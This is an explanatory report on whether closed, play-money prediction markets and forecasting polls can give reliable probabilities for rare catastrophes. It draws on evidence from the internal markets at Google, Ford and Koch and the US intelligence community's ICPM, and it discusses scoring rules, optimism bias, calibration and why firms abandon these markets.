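# Do closed, play-money forecasting pools give reliable signals on rare catastrophes?

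## What is a closed, play-money forecasting pool, and when is its signal reliable?

A forecasting pool combines many people's judgements about whether an event will happen into a single probability. The best-known kind is the prediction market, where members trade contracts whose value depends on the event. The large public markets, such as Kalshi and Polymarket, use real money. Companies and government agencies have run closed, play-money pools. A closed pool admits only people the organisation chooses, such as its staff or holders of a security clearance, and in a play-money pool the members stake points they cannot exchange for cash.

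The first known corporate prediction markets date from the late 1990s, and more than a hundred companies had run one by 2009 (Strumpf, 2009, *The Journal of Prediction Markets*). Google ran one of the most studied, and US intelligence staff have traded on a closed, play-money market called the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM). Most company questions concern ordinary business, such as whether a product will ship on time or how many printers will sell. Some organisations would also like to estimate the probability of rare events, especially disasters. A rare event here means one with a probability of a few per cent or less over the period in question.

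### One contract, from question to settlement

Suppose a bank wants to know how likely a serious failure of its payment system is. The organisers of its pool ask whether an outage will stop card payments for more than 24 hours in a row before 31 December. They offer a contract that pays 1 point if one does and 0 points if not. If the contract trades at 0.02, members read the price as a probability of 2%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher expects to gain by buying, and anyone who thinks it is lower expects to gain by selling, so the price settles where buying and selling balance.

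Most corporate pools use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, so buyers don't need to find a seller as they would on a stock exchange. The program shifts its price a little after every trade. Berg and Proebsting, who ran many markets at Microsoft, set out the economist Robin Hanson's formulas for this in the same issue. One constant in the formulas controls how quickly the price moves. Suppose the bank's organisers set it to 100.

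An engineer has watched the backup system fail a test and puts the chance of a long outage at 5%. She can buy 95 contracts before the price climbs from 0.02 to 0.05, and they cost her about 3.1 points in all. After the deadline, the organisers settle the contracts by deciding whether the outage happened. If it did, she collects 95 points, a gain of about 92, and if not, she loses her 3.1. If 5% was the right figure, her contracts return 4.75 points on average, a gain of about 1.6. If the old price of 2% was right, they return 1.9 on average, a loss of about 1.2. Every other member can see that the price has risen from 2% to 5%.

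A forecasting question must be worded carefully so that it is clear how to settle it. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes a contract on how many US Senate seats each party would win in 1994. The day after the election, Richard Shelby, a Democratic senator, became a Republican. Siemens ran an internal market on whether a software project would meet its deadline, and the client then changed the deadline. The bank would have to decide beforehand whether a failure that hits only some cards counts.

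A price is also not exactly a probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that reading it as one assumes traders don't mind risk. According to Collins's summary in *Prediction markets*, the economist Charles Manski argues that the price depends jointly on what traders believe, how much they have to spend and how they feel about risk. In a play-money pool, traders can spend only the points they hold.

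### Why an organisation would want play money, closed entry or a poll

Play money and closed entry are separate choices. *Meta plans to release AI-powered prediction market app, documents show* (Allyn, 2026) describes a planned app that uses play money but is meant for the public. Early markets at Hewlett-Packard and Siemens admitted only 20 to 60 people, who traded for real money, and the firms subsidised them by giving out starting portfolios or matching deposits.

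Pools usually use play money because of gambling law. In *Private Prediction Markets and the Law*, the law professor Bell (2009) writes that a gamble under US law generally needs a prize, an element of chance and a stake of some value. Members who bet free points for bragging rights put up no money and win nothing material. Pools can still offer small prizes. At Microsoft, Berg and Proebsting turned points into raffle tickets and added a lesser prize for the top trader. They avoided rewarding only the leaders because that would give traders a reason to make risky bets that don't match their beliefs.

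The legal reason for using play money has weakened in the United States. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, has taken a hands-off approach to real-money event betting, and the law firm Littler puts the 2025 volume at about $28 billion. The law is still unsettled, though. Gaskin, writing for Corporate Compliance Insights, describes a dispute over whether the states or the federal government should regulate these platforms that looks bound for the Supreme Court. Whatever the law, play money also keeps wealthy members from buying influence over the price, because members can build up points only by being right.

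Closing a pool to outsiders protects sensitive information, such as a price on whether a product will fail, which Bell thinks would quite likely count as a trade secret. He also warns that insider trading rules apply to play-money pools, because an employee could read the internal price and then trade the company's shares. One of his remedies is to run separate markets for executives and for everyone else, which would divide an already small group of traders. A closed pool also lets staff bet on what they know, which may be illegal on a public prediction market. In February 2026 the CFTC asserted that it can police trading on misappropriated confidential information in public prediction markets, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes in *Betting on Company Information*. In *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*, Parisi cites press reports that KPMG and Google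 employees allegedly profited from inside information on public platforms.

Strumpf's more interesting reason is that knowledge inside a company does not reach executives well. Middle managers decide what executives hear, and they may leave out whatever reflects badly on them. Front-line staff have little to gain from contradicting their managers, but anonymous trading gives them a way to do it. A pool can only combine what its members know, however. Strumpf observes that markets have struggled when the people with the decisive information cannot take part, as with the decisions of a secretive government committee. Wolfers and Zitzewitz make a similar point about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, where poor public information misled traders as much as everyone else.

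An organisation can also replace trading with a prediction poll, in which each member states a probability, the organisers combine the answers by formula, and each member receives a score after settlement. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one forecaster who says 40% and another who says 10%. A simple average would be 25%, but a more elaborate formula could give more weight to the forecaster with the better record. Members of a poll don't need anyone to take the other side of a bet, and the organisers have a record of what each person thought.

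Polls and markets perform about equally well when the organisers run both carefully. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a poll or a market to forecast 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers. Team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, and corrected for systematic error. Atanasov and colleagues later compared team polls with a market that used an automated market maker and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. In both systems, small groups chosen for past accuracy did better than larger crowds.

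### Scoring forecasts of unlikely events

Calibration, the most familiar test of a forecaster, means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Calibration alone is not enough. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of weather that alternates every day between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on sunny days, while another says 50% every day. Both are well calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

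Scoring rules measure more than calibration. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Some authors add the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles every score. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so 0 is perfect and more negative scores are worse. Under both rules, forecasters score best on average by stating the probability they believe.

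For a 1% forecast the Brier score is 0.01² = 0.0001 if nothing happens and 0.99² = 0.98 if the event occurs. The log scores are ln 0.99, about -0.01, and ln 0.01, about -4.6. Here is the same sum for a forecaster who had said 0.1%:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | -0.010 | -4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | -0.001 | -6.9 |

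If the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score less than 2% worse than a forecast of 1%, but a log score 50% worse. The Brier scores are close because they depend on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and the two forecasts are only 0.9 percentage points apart. Jewson's *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 1 in 400 and zero for an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. Zero gets the better Brier score on average, even though it implies the event is impossible. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for unlikely events, zero gets a better average Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

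Under the log score, a forecast of zero receives minus infinity if the event occurs. For that reason, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who needs to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones. That sensitivity also means a single surprise can outweigh a long record of forecasts.

### Level, ranking and change

People who consult a pool about disasters may want the right *level*, the right *ranking* or useful *change*. The level is the probability itself, such as whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%. A bank deciding how much to spend on a second data centre needs the right level, since a tenfold error in the probability is a tenfold error in the expected loss. The ranking is whether hazard A is likelier than hazard B, which is enough for deciding what to inspect first. Useful change means that the price rises before trouble and stays fairly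 steady otherwise.

A pool can get the ranking right and the level badly wrong. Take 1,000 questions about possible accidents. A hundred concern dangerous sites, where 10 accidents happen, and 900 concern safe sites, where none do. Foster and Hart split the Brier score into two parts that add up to the total: a calibration part, which is the error in the stated numbers, and a refinement part, which is the variation left among questions that received the same number. Three imaginary pools then compare as follows, with averages over all 1,000 questions:

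| Pool's forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every site | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | -0.056 |
| 1% for dangerous sites, 0.1% for safe ones | 0.0008 | 0.0090 | 0.0098 | -0.048 |
| 10% for dangerous sites, 0% for safe ones | 0 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | -0.033 |

The pool that gives every site a 1% chance is right on average but doesn't rank the sites. The pool in the middle row ranks them correctly but puts the dangerous ones ten times too low, yet it scores better than the first pool under both rules. Anyone who used its forecasts to set a safety budget for the dangerous sites would underspend by a factor of ten. All three Brier scores are within 0.001 of each other, so a good average score on unlikely events is very little help in telling these pools apart.

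A jump in a market's price can be informative even if a single case can't show whether the starting price was right. In 2003 a betting exchange offered a contract on whether Admiral John Poindexter, a senior official at the Pentagon's research agency, would be out of his job by the end of August. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that it first traded at around 40%, then jumped to about 80% within minutes of the first reports of an impending resignation, hours before the news was widely known. It drifted back towards 50% and closed at 96% on the day he submitted his resignation letter. Similarly, traders in the Siemens market were sure the project would be late while the firm's planning tools still showed that it could finish on time.

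A contract whose price climbs from 5% to 15% before an accident can be a good alarm even if the true chances were 0.5% and 2%. A price that stays at 1% all year, for a kind of accident that happens one year in a hundred, is accurate but gives no warning. Judging an alarm also requires counting the times the price rose and no accident followed, which anecdotes tend to leave out. The Poindexter and Siemens prices moved because some traders had seen signs of what was coming, and if an accident gives no such signs, nobody has a reason to trade.

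It is hard to judge how well these pools forecast catastrophes because their records come almost entirely from ordinary events. Questions about launch dates and elections settle often and frequently go either way, so a few hundred of them provide a good deal of information about a pool. Disasters are few, and a run of quiet years is consistent with almost any low probability. If a pool asks 100 independent questions and none of the events happens, that result had a 37% chance of occurring if each event's true probability was 1%, and a 90% chance if it was 0.1%, so it is weak evidence for choosing between the two. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 forecasts and two rival probabilities, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000. By their test, more than 12 events would favour the higher probability, fewer than 2 would favour the lower one, and anything in between would favour neither. The expected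 counts are 10 and about 3, so even 10,000 forecasts would usually not be enough to choose between them.

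## How well have companies' internal markets predicted?

The fullest record of closed corporate pools comes from Cowgill and Zitzewitz, whose *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015) covers trading at Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate they call Firm X. Their 2013 working paper identifies Firm X as Koch Industries and gives detailed figures. Cowgill helped start Google's market while he worked there, so he was not a neutral outsider. The two economists concluded that prices at all three firms were reasonably well calibrated and beat the other forecasts available to managers. However, some of the errors they found would matter a lot in a market on disasters.

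### Who traded, and for what

Google opened its first market, Prophit, to every employee. Most of its serious questions were about whether the company would meet its quarterly targets, such as launching a product on time or reaching a certain number of Gmail users. Google also ran questions on outside news, and a third of its markets were for fun, to keep people trading. Ford invited staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design to forecast weekly sales of six vehicle lines and whether focus groups would like proposed car features. Koch hand-picked 58 employees, of whom 57 took part, and asked them almost entirely about things outside the company, such as commodity prices, unemployment and elections.

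| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Average trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |

Traders at Google, Ford and Koch all used play money, and the prizes were small. Google gave each trader the same number of points at the start of a quarter and converted their final balance into raffle tickets. The prize budget was $10,000 a quarter, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Ford raffled several $100 gift certificates. Koch offered no prizes but publicised the names of its most successful traders. Cowgill and Zitzewitz thought the publicity might tempt traders to buy low-priced contracts in the hope of a big win, which would push up the prices of unlikely outcomes, but Koch's prices showed little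 sign of this.

Google's traders had to find a colleague to take the other side of each trade, while Ford and Koch used an automated market maker. Koch's markets averaged about nine trades each, compared with more than 260 at Google.

### Prices against the companies' own forecasters

Ford offers the cleanest test because it employs an expert to forecast vehicle sales and takes those forecasts seriously when planning production. The expert issued each forecast 11 days before the sales week began, and the vast majority of traders could not see it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each expert forecast with the market's forecast from just before its release, which gave them 78 comparisons across six vehicle lines and 13 weeks.

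The researchers measured accuracy by mean squared error, the Brier score's counterpart for quantities such as sales. The market's error was about 25% lower than the expert's. Because the gaps between forecast and result are squared, a typical miss was about 14% smaller. The p-value was 0.104, so if the market and the expert were equally good, a difference this large would turn up about one time in ten. That is encouraging evidence from a small sample, but it falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The expert also knew things that the traders did not. The best combination of the two forecasts gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38.

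Google and Koch had no official forecasts to compare with their markets, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred forecasts from the way the questions were set up. When a question had a numerical answer, the organisers asked a knowledgeable person, such as the Gmail product manager, to divide the possible answers into ranges that seemed equally likely. The middle of those ranges can serve as that person's best guess. Koch also ran markets on whether a number would be above or below a threshold chosen to make the two outcomes equally likely. The researchers compared these implied forecasts with market prices from the first day of trading.

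| Comparison | Observations | Market's squared error as a share of the expert's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales | 78 | 0.74 | 0.104 |
| Google, demand for products | 257 | 0.73 | 0.00004 |
| Koch, economic numbers in ranges | 1,330 | 0.92 | 0.002 |
| Koch, above or below a threshold | 748 | 0.91 | 0.002 |

The market was more accurate in all four comparisons, but the ones at Google and Koch are less demanding. The researchers acknowledge that a product manager who sets ranges for a staff betting game may not try as hard as a professional forecaster at Ford. The gains at Koch are also modest, since a squared error 8% or 9% lower means a typical miss only 4% or 5% smaller.

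### Optimism at Google and Ford

The most important bias at Google was optimism. Cowgill and Zitzewitz labelled each contract by whether its outcome would be good or bad for the company. Contracts on the best outcome were overpriced by about 10 points relative to contracts on neutral outcomes.

Most of this optimism came from questions about whether projects would finish on time, where the error was about 24 points. The error was smaller, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, on product quality and on demand for Google's products. On outside news, traders were too pessimistic. They were therefore most optimistic about the things that Google's own staff controlled. Since they overpriced contracts on projects finishing on time, they must have underpriced contracts on projects finishing late. An accident caused by the company's own systems would resemble a late project more than it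 resembles outside news. It is unclear how a 24-point error on fairly even questions would carry over to a contract that ought to trade at 2%, but the direction of the error is worrying because it could lead traders to underestimate the risk of such an accident.

Staff may have bet optimistically to make their projects look good to management, or they may have believed in their bets. The researchers found some support for both. Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades and leaned towards optimism, though the tilt was statistically clear only for the friends. That could be strategy or overconfidence. The effect of Google's share price is harder to explain as strategy. When the shares rose 2%, roughly a normal daily movement, prices of good outcomes were 3 to 4 points higher than on an average day, and the effect had gone by the second day after the rise. New employees,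 most of whom had come straight from university, were also more optimistic than others. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that these employees may have mistaken the company's targets for forecasts.

Software engineers were also knowledgeable, but they tended to bet against the overpriced contracts and earned higher returns than their colleagues. This suggests that the best people to have in a closed pool are those who understand a project but won't be judged on it. An organisation also can't assume that a large number of traders will form their opinions independently. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the same market, found strong correlations in trading among people who sat within a few feet of each other.

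Ford's markets on car features had the least accurate prices in the study. Each contract paid out if enough people in a focus group were interested in the feature at a stated price. On average, the contracts traded about 11 points above what they eventually paid, and those below 70% were badly overpriced. Features with mixed support among employees seem never to have reached the required level of interest. The same pattern appeared in trades after the hundredth in each contract, so the cause probably wasn't too little trading to move prices away from the market maker's 50% starting point. Ford still used the results. It said in 2011 that it had decided against an in-car vacuum cleaner and a branded bike carrier based on trading in these markets.

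Optimism is a less certain explanation for Ford's problem. A Ford trader who expected a good result always had to buy, so the data can't separate optimism from a preference for buying over selling. The 2013 paper lists an optimism bias at both Google and Ford, but the abstract of the 2015 article mentions one only at Google.

Koch's market had almost no bias, but it differed from the other firms' markets in several ways at once, so its result doesn't show that 57 well-chosen people are enough. Its traders were experienced, they stayed for years, and they bet on events that nobody at Koch controlled. An internal pool on a company's own accidents would have at most the first two of these features.

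### Why the bias faded, and whether it would in a disaster market

The optimism bias in Google's prices was about 20 points at the start of the period and had disappeared by the end. Cowgill and Zitzewitz explain that traders with more experience or better past results bet against the mispriced contracts, and that unsuccessful traders were more likely to drop out. At Google, only 36% of the people who traded in one quarter traded in the next, so the mix of traders could change quickly. At Koch, 97% of those who traded in a month were still trading two months later.

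Google's traders seem to have improved by seeing many contracts settle, but more trading in a single contract did not seem to help. Optimism bias was close to zero in the first few trades of a market and reached about 16 points among trades 101 to 200. Only 46 of the 157 markets in that analysis had that many trades, and they may have been unusual, such as markets on projects that a lot of people cared about.

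Members of a market on rare events would get very little of that feedback. Suppose a company asks every quarter about 20 accidents, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance that none of them happens in a given quarter is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. A trader who sells every accident contract down to almost zero will make a small profit in most quarters and look like one of the best forecasters in the firm. A trader who correctly keeps buying at 0.5% will lose in most quarters and may well give up. The sorting that corrected Google's optimism about deadlines could therefore push prices in a disaster market too low, at least until the first accident.

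### What the cheap contracts can tell us

To check calibration, Cowgill and Zitzewitz sorted trades into 20 groups by price, from 0–5% up to 95–100%, and compared each group's average price with its average payoff. At Google and Koch, contracts below 20% were slightly underpriced, so unlikely outcomes happened a little more often than the prices implied. Contracts above 20% were slightly overpriced.

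For Google's markets, the researchers fitted a straight line relating a contract's error to how far its price was from an even split between the possible outcomes. In a market with five outcomes, where an even split is 20% each, the line implies that an outcome trading at 5% came true about 7.5% of the time. This underpricing of unlikely outcomes is the reverse of the longshot bias that much of the theory predicts. However, a line fitted across all prices is only a rough guide to the lowest ones. The pattern was weaker at Koch, where one regression points the other way.

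These results don't show how the markets would do on events with a probability of 1% or less, because the lowest price group is five percentage points wide. If half the contracts in that group traded at 0.5% and half at 4.5%, and every outcome had a 2.5% chance, the average price and the average payoff would both be 2.5%, so the group would look perfectly calibrated. But traders would have priced the first half at a fifth of the true probability and the second half at nearly twice the true probability.

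The markets also covered few rare events because of how the organisers designed them. Google usually split a numerical question into five ranges that an expert thought equally likely, so each started at around 20%. Koch used between 3 and 10 ranges, or a single threshold with even odds. Google officially advised staff to set targets they would meet 65% of the time. These are sensible choices for a firm that wants informative forecasts, since people learn little from a question with an obvious answer.

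Some contracts did fall to very low prices, but probably because their outcomes had become nearly impossible by then. Suppose one of Google's ranges was "more than 6 million new users" and the product had gained 2 million with a week to go. The price would drop to about 1%, and anyone who could see the current total could work out why. Pricing a 1% chance of a major failure over the next year is much harder because there is no running total. About 40% of Koch's markets did concern events that would either happen or not, such as government bailouts. Some of those may have been unlikely from the start, but the published calibration results don't separate them from the other markets.

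Google also kept some of its most serious subjects out of its internal market, including projects it judged too secret to share with all staff and the targets that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A company would probably exclude a contract on a disastrous security breach too.

### Smaller trials at Hewlett-Packard, Intel, Siemens and elsewhere

Most of the other corporate trials were much smaller. The real-money markets at Hewlett-Packard, which forecast sales, and at Siemens had only a few dozen traders each. The Siemens traders correctly forecast that a project would be late, but one correct answer to a yes-or-no question is almost no evidence of how often staff see what the planning tools miss.

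Intel's trial was closer in size to Ford's. Cowgill and Zitzewitz count 46 combinations of product and sales period at Intel and 78 at Ford. Intel's trial may not have been a market in the usual sense, though. Midas Oracle's *INTEL BUSINESS CASE* reports that two veterans of the field, Emile Servan-Schreiber and Chris Hibbert, strongly doubted that the participants were trading at all. Nokia ran three experimental markets, one of them on smartphone sales. Microsoft had run 15 to 20 markets by 2006, on questions such as when a feature would work or how many bugs users would report (BusinessWeek, 2006). Bug counts are relevant to accidents because bugs are common enough to count and some lead to serious failures.

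### Google's second attempt

Google tried again in 2020, during the pandemic, when software engineer Dan Schwarz created a new market called Gleangen. Schwarz and Taylor (2021) report in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* that by December 2021 more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions on subjects including COVID-19, engineering milestones and new technology. The market later grew to more than 15,000 users, with over 1,000 trading each month, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Daniel Schwarz*.

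Members did not need to understand trading. They gave a probability range and a confidence level, which the software converted into buy and sell offers and matched with opposing ones. Anyone could propose a question, and moderators fixed the wording. The rewards were play money, badges and a place on a leaderboard. Successful forecasters could stake more on their predictions, which gave them more influence over the price. This is a reasonable way to reward skill on ordinary questions, but on rare disasters it would give more influence to whoever had been betting that nothing would happen.

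Schwarz and Taylor published a calibration chart for the first 200 probability questions. It sorts them into ten groups by the market's forecast, at several points between six months and one week before the answer was known. They describe the market as fairly accurate. If the questions were evenly spread, each group would have 20, and one extra event would move a group's result by five percentage points. The lowest group also combines all forecasts from 0 to 10%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* was less favorable, saying that traders in a real-money market would have removed the errors visible in the chart.

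Whatever its accuracy, Gleangen had little effect on how Google was run. Employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten had seen no evidence that executives paid much attention to it. Its most popular use was to predict when staff would have to return to the office, which was useful to them but did little to help the company make strategic decisions.

Part of the trouble was the choice of questions. *The death and life of prediction markets at Google*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, quotes an essay in which Schwarz says his market asked when Google would add language models to Gmail. Executives would rather have known when Microsoft would add them to Outlook. He thinks markets on a company's own progress run into operational problems and office politics that forecasts about competitors mostly avoid.

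His advice makes sense for a company that wants a market its managers will tolerate, but it gives up much of the inside knowledge a closed pool is meant to draw on. Google's staff know much more about Gmail than the public does, but may know no more about Outlook than anyone else who follows the industry. The same trade-off would arise with accidents, because engineers know most about the weaknesses of their own systems, and managers find questions about those weaknesses the most awkward.

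Insider trading law was another obstacle. In an interview quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, explained that the events the company most wanted to forecast, such as acquisitions, were too sensitive to show traders. Few questions were important to the company without revealing financially important information.

### Do firms drop these markets because they fail?

The economics blog Marginal Revolution covered *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015) under the headline *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well*. Robin Hanson, a strong, longtime advocate of prediction markets, replied that this depends on what "worked" means, because the companies had discontinued their markets. Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports the exchange.

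His objection has some merit. Running a market takes staff time, which is worthwhile only if the forecasts lead to better decisions. A firm that found its market valuable would presumably keep it. The improvement at Koch, a typical error 4% or 5% smaller, might not justify much effort. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a report for the lending company Upstart, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) reviewed the corporate record and found that these markets consistently fail to catch on. They blame poor software, the difficulty of writing good questions and the social disruption a market can cause, and they recommend other forecasting methods for most purposes.

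The opposing argument is that the markets work and managers dislike the results. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it had forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle that they were not free to name. They suggest several reasons why a sensible executive might do this. A market price shows a project's poor prospects before launch, and the people in charge may prefer to be judged later by something vaguer. Executives may already know about the trouble and not want other staff to find out, especially if optimistic employees work harder. A price showing that a major project is about to fail could also be inside information, so the company might have to restrict its employees' share trading or tell investors early.

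Some managers respond well to a market's warning. Google had missed its target of hiring a particular senior executive six quarters in a row, and traders had consistently bet against the hire. At a company-wide meeting, a senior manager joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." The company then changed its plans for the team and its idea of whom to hire, and filled the job that quarter. Traders who had bet on another failure lost points because management had taken the warning seriously. In ITBusiness.ca's *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*, Cowgill gives another example, of a manager who found glitches in a project after the market had shown it running late.

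The political explanation is plausible, but four anonymous cases are weak evidence, and nobody has counted the markets that delivered bad news and survived. It doesn't fit Google's experience very well either. According to Astral Codex Ten, Prophit wound down because its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it. Gleangen did not end in a confrontation with management, and Schwarz still calls it Google's current market in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026). He also points out that Metaculus, a public forecasting site where he used to work, has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts with very little effect on institutions. It seems that a pool can be accurate and free of interference and still have no readers who need its forecasts.

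A direct test of the markets' value would compare similar projects with and without a market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to do this at Google by randomly choosing which targets got one. They dropped the idea after calculating that there were too few suitable targets to detect anything but an implausibly large effect on projects.

Even if only a few firms close their markets for political reasons, the good results are weaker evidence, because the markets that last long enough to be studied belong to companies that were willing to hear the forecasts and share the data with economists. A contract on a catastrophe caused by the company itself is the kind most likely to get a market closed, so a pool with a good record on sales and launch dates may never have been tested on one.

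## How well has the US intelligence community's internal market predicted?

Intelligence agencies forecast wars, coups and weapons tests, which are closer to the disasters an organisation might want to predict than the sales, deadlines and product launches that companies mostly ask their pools about. Most of the evidence concerns the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), which US intelligence staff used from 2010 to 2020.

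### From a cancelled Pentagon market to a classified one

The Pentagon tried to set up a market first, but it never opened. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government wanted its agencies to share information better, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) developed the Policy Analysis Market, where participants would have invested in futures on geopolitical events. The Pentagon cancelled it in July 2003, within a day of the story breaking. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, attribute its quick end to controversy about people betting on national security. The betting exchange's contract on Admiral Poindexter's job came out of the same scandal, because his office had sponsored the project.

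The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, made the next attempt in 2010, when it launched the ICPM with the Director of National Intelligence's office for analytic standards. The market ran on a classified network and admitted only government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance. Members traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. They estimate that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, or about 44 each.

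Several hundred members took part regularly, far more than the 57 traders at Koch, but they may not always have traded on their honest beliefs. One policy expert interviewed by Ciocca and colleagues recalled "a fair amount of gaming" in the classified version of the government's forecasting platforms. The researchers prefer prediction polls partly because they worry that markets reward people for the timing of their trades as well as for being right.

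### Comparing prices with written reports

The best-known test of the ICPM compared its prices with the forecasts in the agencies' usual written reports. Analysts seldom give numbers in these reports. They write that something is likely, or that they cannot rule it out. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, therefore asked other analysts to turn the wording into probabilities. Both men worked at MITRE, a non-profit research contractor. IARPA, which had launched the market, paid for the study.

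The researchers started with 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014, each written jointly by respected analysts from several agencies. They picked out forecasts and turned them into questions with a deadline. In their made-up example, the forecast is that one armed group might confront another's militia and set off widespread fighting. The resulting question is whether the two groups will have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014, meaning at least 100 deaths within a week and at least 10 on each side. Of the final 99 questions, 71 were as precise as this, and 28 kept the vaguer language of the reports.

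The ICPM's administrators posted the questions on the market while five experienced analysts who did not trade there read the reports. For each question, an analyst first wrote down a personal probability, then read the report and estimated the probability that its wording implied. The analyst then adjusted that estimate for recent events and gave an updated personal probability. The analysts had demanding jobs, and none covered every question. Sixteen questions had only one reader, and none had all five.

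Stastny and Lehner then compared the readers' estimates with the market price on the day each reader answered. They measured absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 70% for an event that happens has an error of 0.30. The market's average error was 0.302, and the reports' was 0.416. The market was closer on 69 of the 99 questions, and the difference in average error was far too large to be due to chance.

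One obvious explanation is that the traders had fresher news. The administrators posted the questions between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. If news explained the market's lead, the lead should have been bigger after longer delays, but it was smaller:

| Days between report and posting | Questions | Market's lead in average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 35 | 22 | 0.170 |
| 36 to 50 | 53 | 0.117 |
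| More than 50 | 24 | 0.017 |

The readers' estimates adjusted for recent events were not much better either, with an average error of 0.394. Stastny and Lehner concluded that fresher news could explain only part of the difference. That is reasonable, but the last row of the table also weakens the case for the market, because its lead nearly disappeared on those 24 questions and nobody knows why.

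### Did the study measure the reports or the readers?

In a 2019 critique, David Mandel, who studies intelligence analysis, doubted that the readers could write down their own probability and then ignore it while interpreting a report. Their own probabilities correlated at 0.52 with the ones they attributed to the reports. Their own were also more accurate, which would be surprising if they had faithfully extracted the views of the government's chosen experts. Mandel thought the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it.

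He then compared the readers' personal forecasts directly with the market's. By Brier score, the readers were not significantly worse than the market, and after reading the reports they were marginally better. Each reader had worked alone, without a crowd to average out mistakes. The market looks better by absolute error, averaging 0.302 against 0.371 for the readers' first personal forecasts, so which was more accurate depends partly on the measure.

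Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answered the first objection with an example. Suppose someone guesses Toronto's average temperature for each month of the coming year, then copies down the forecasts from a website. The two lists will be highly correlated because summers are warm and winters are cold, even though copying leaves no room for bias. Two forecasts of the same events should therefore agree to some extent even without bias.

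To measure how much readers' own opinions biased their interpretations of the reports, Lehner and Stastny compared each reader's personal forecasts with other readers' interpretations. One person's opinions can't distort another person's reading, so this correlation gives a baseline. It averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when the forecasts and interpretations came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these correlations is about 0.12, so they attribute roughly 12% of the variation in interpretations to bias. The baseline is unreliable, however, because the correlations between different pairs of readers ranged from -0.40 to 0.63, and some were based on about 20 questions.

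They also argued that bias would not spoil the comparison, because they wanted to know how accurate the reports were *as readers understood them*. An analyst who writes "fair chance" may have no number in mind, so there may be no correct way to translate the phrase into one.

The reply seems right that the correlation is weaker evidence of bias than Mandel supposed, but it does not address his finding that five people working alone did about as well as the market. The evidence still supports the modest conclusion that officials who wanted a probability would have done better to use the market price than to estimate one from the report. Much of the market's advantage may come from the vagueness of the reports. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. Mandel proposed a cleaner test, in which analysts working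 in the conventional way would answer the same questions as the market, with some giving numerical probabilities from the start.

### What the market's prices were worth

Stastny and Lehner also checked calibration by sorting the forecasts into five groups. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Probability given | Market: questions | Market: happened | Reports: questions | Reports: happened |
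|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 33 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| 20–40% | 35 | 4 | 29 | 1 |
| 40–60% | 10 | 3 | 22 | 2 |
| 60–80% | 15 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 80–100% | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

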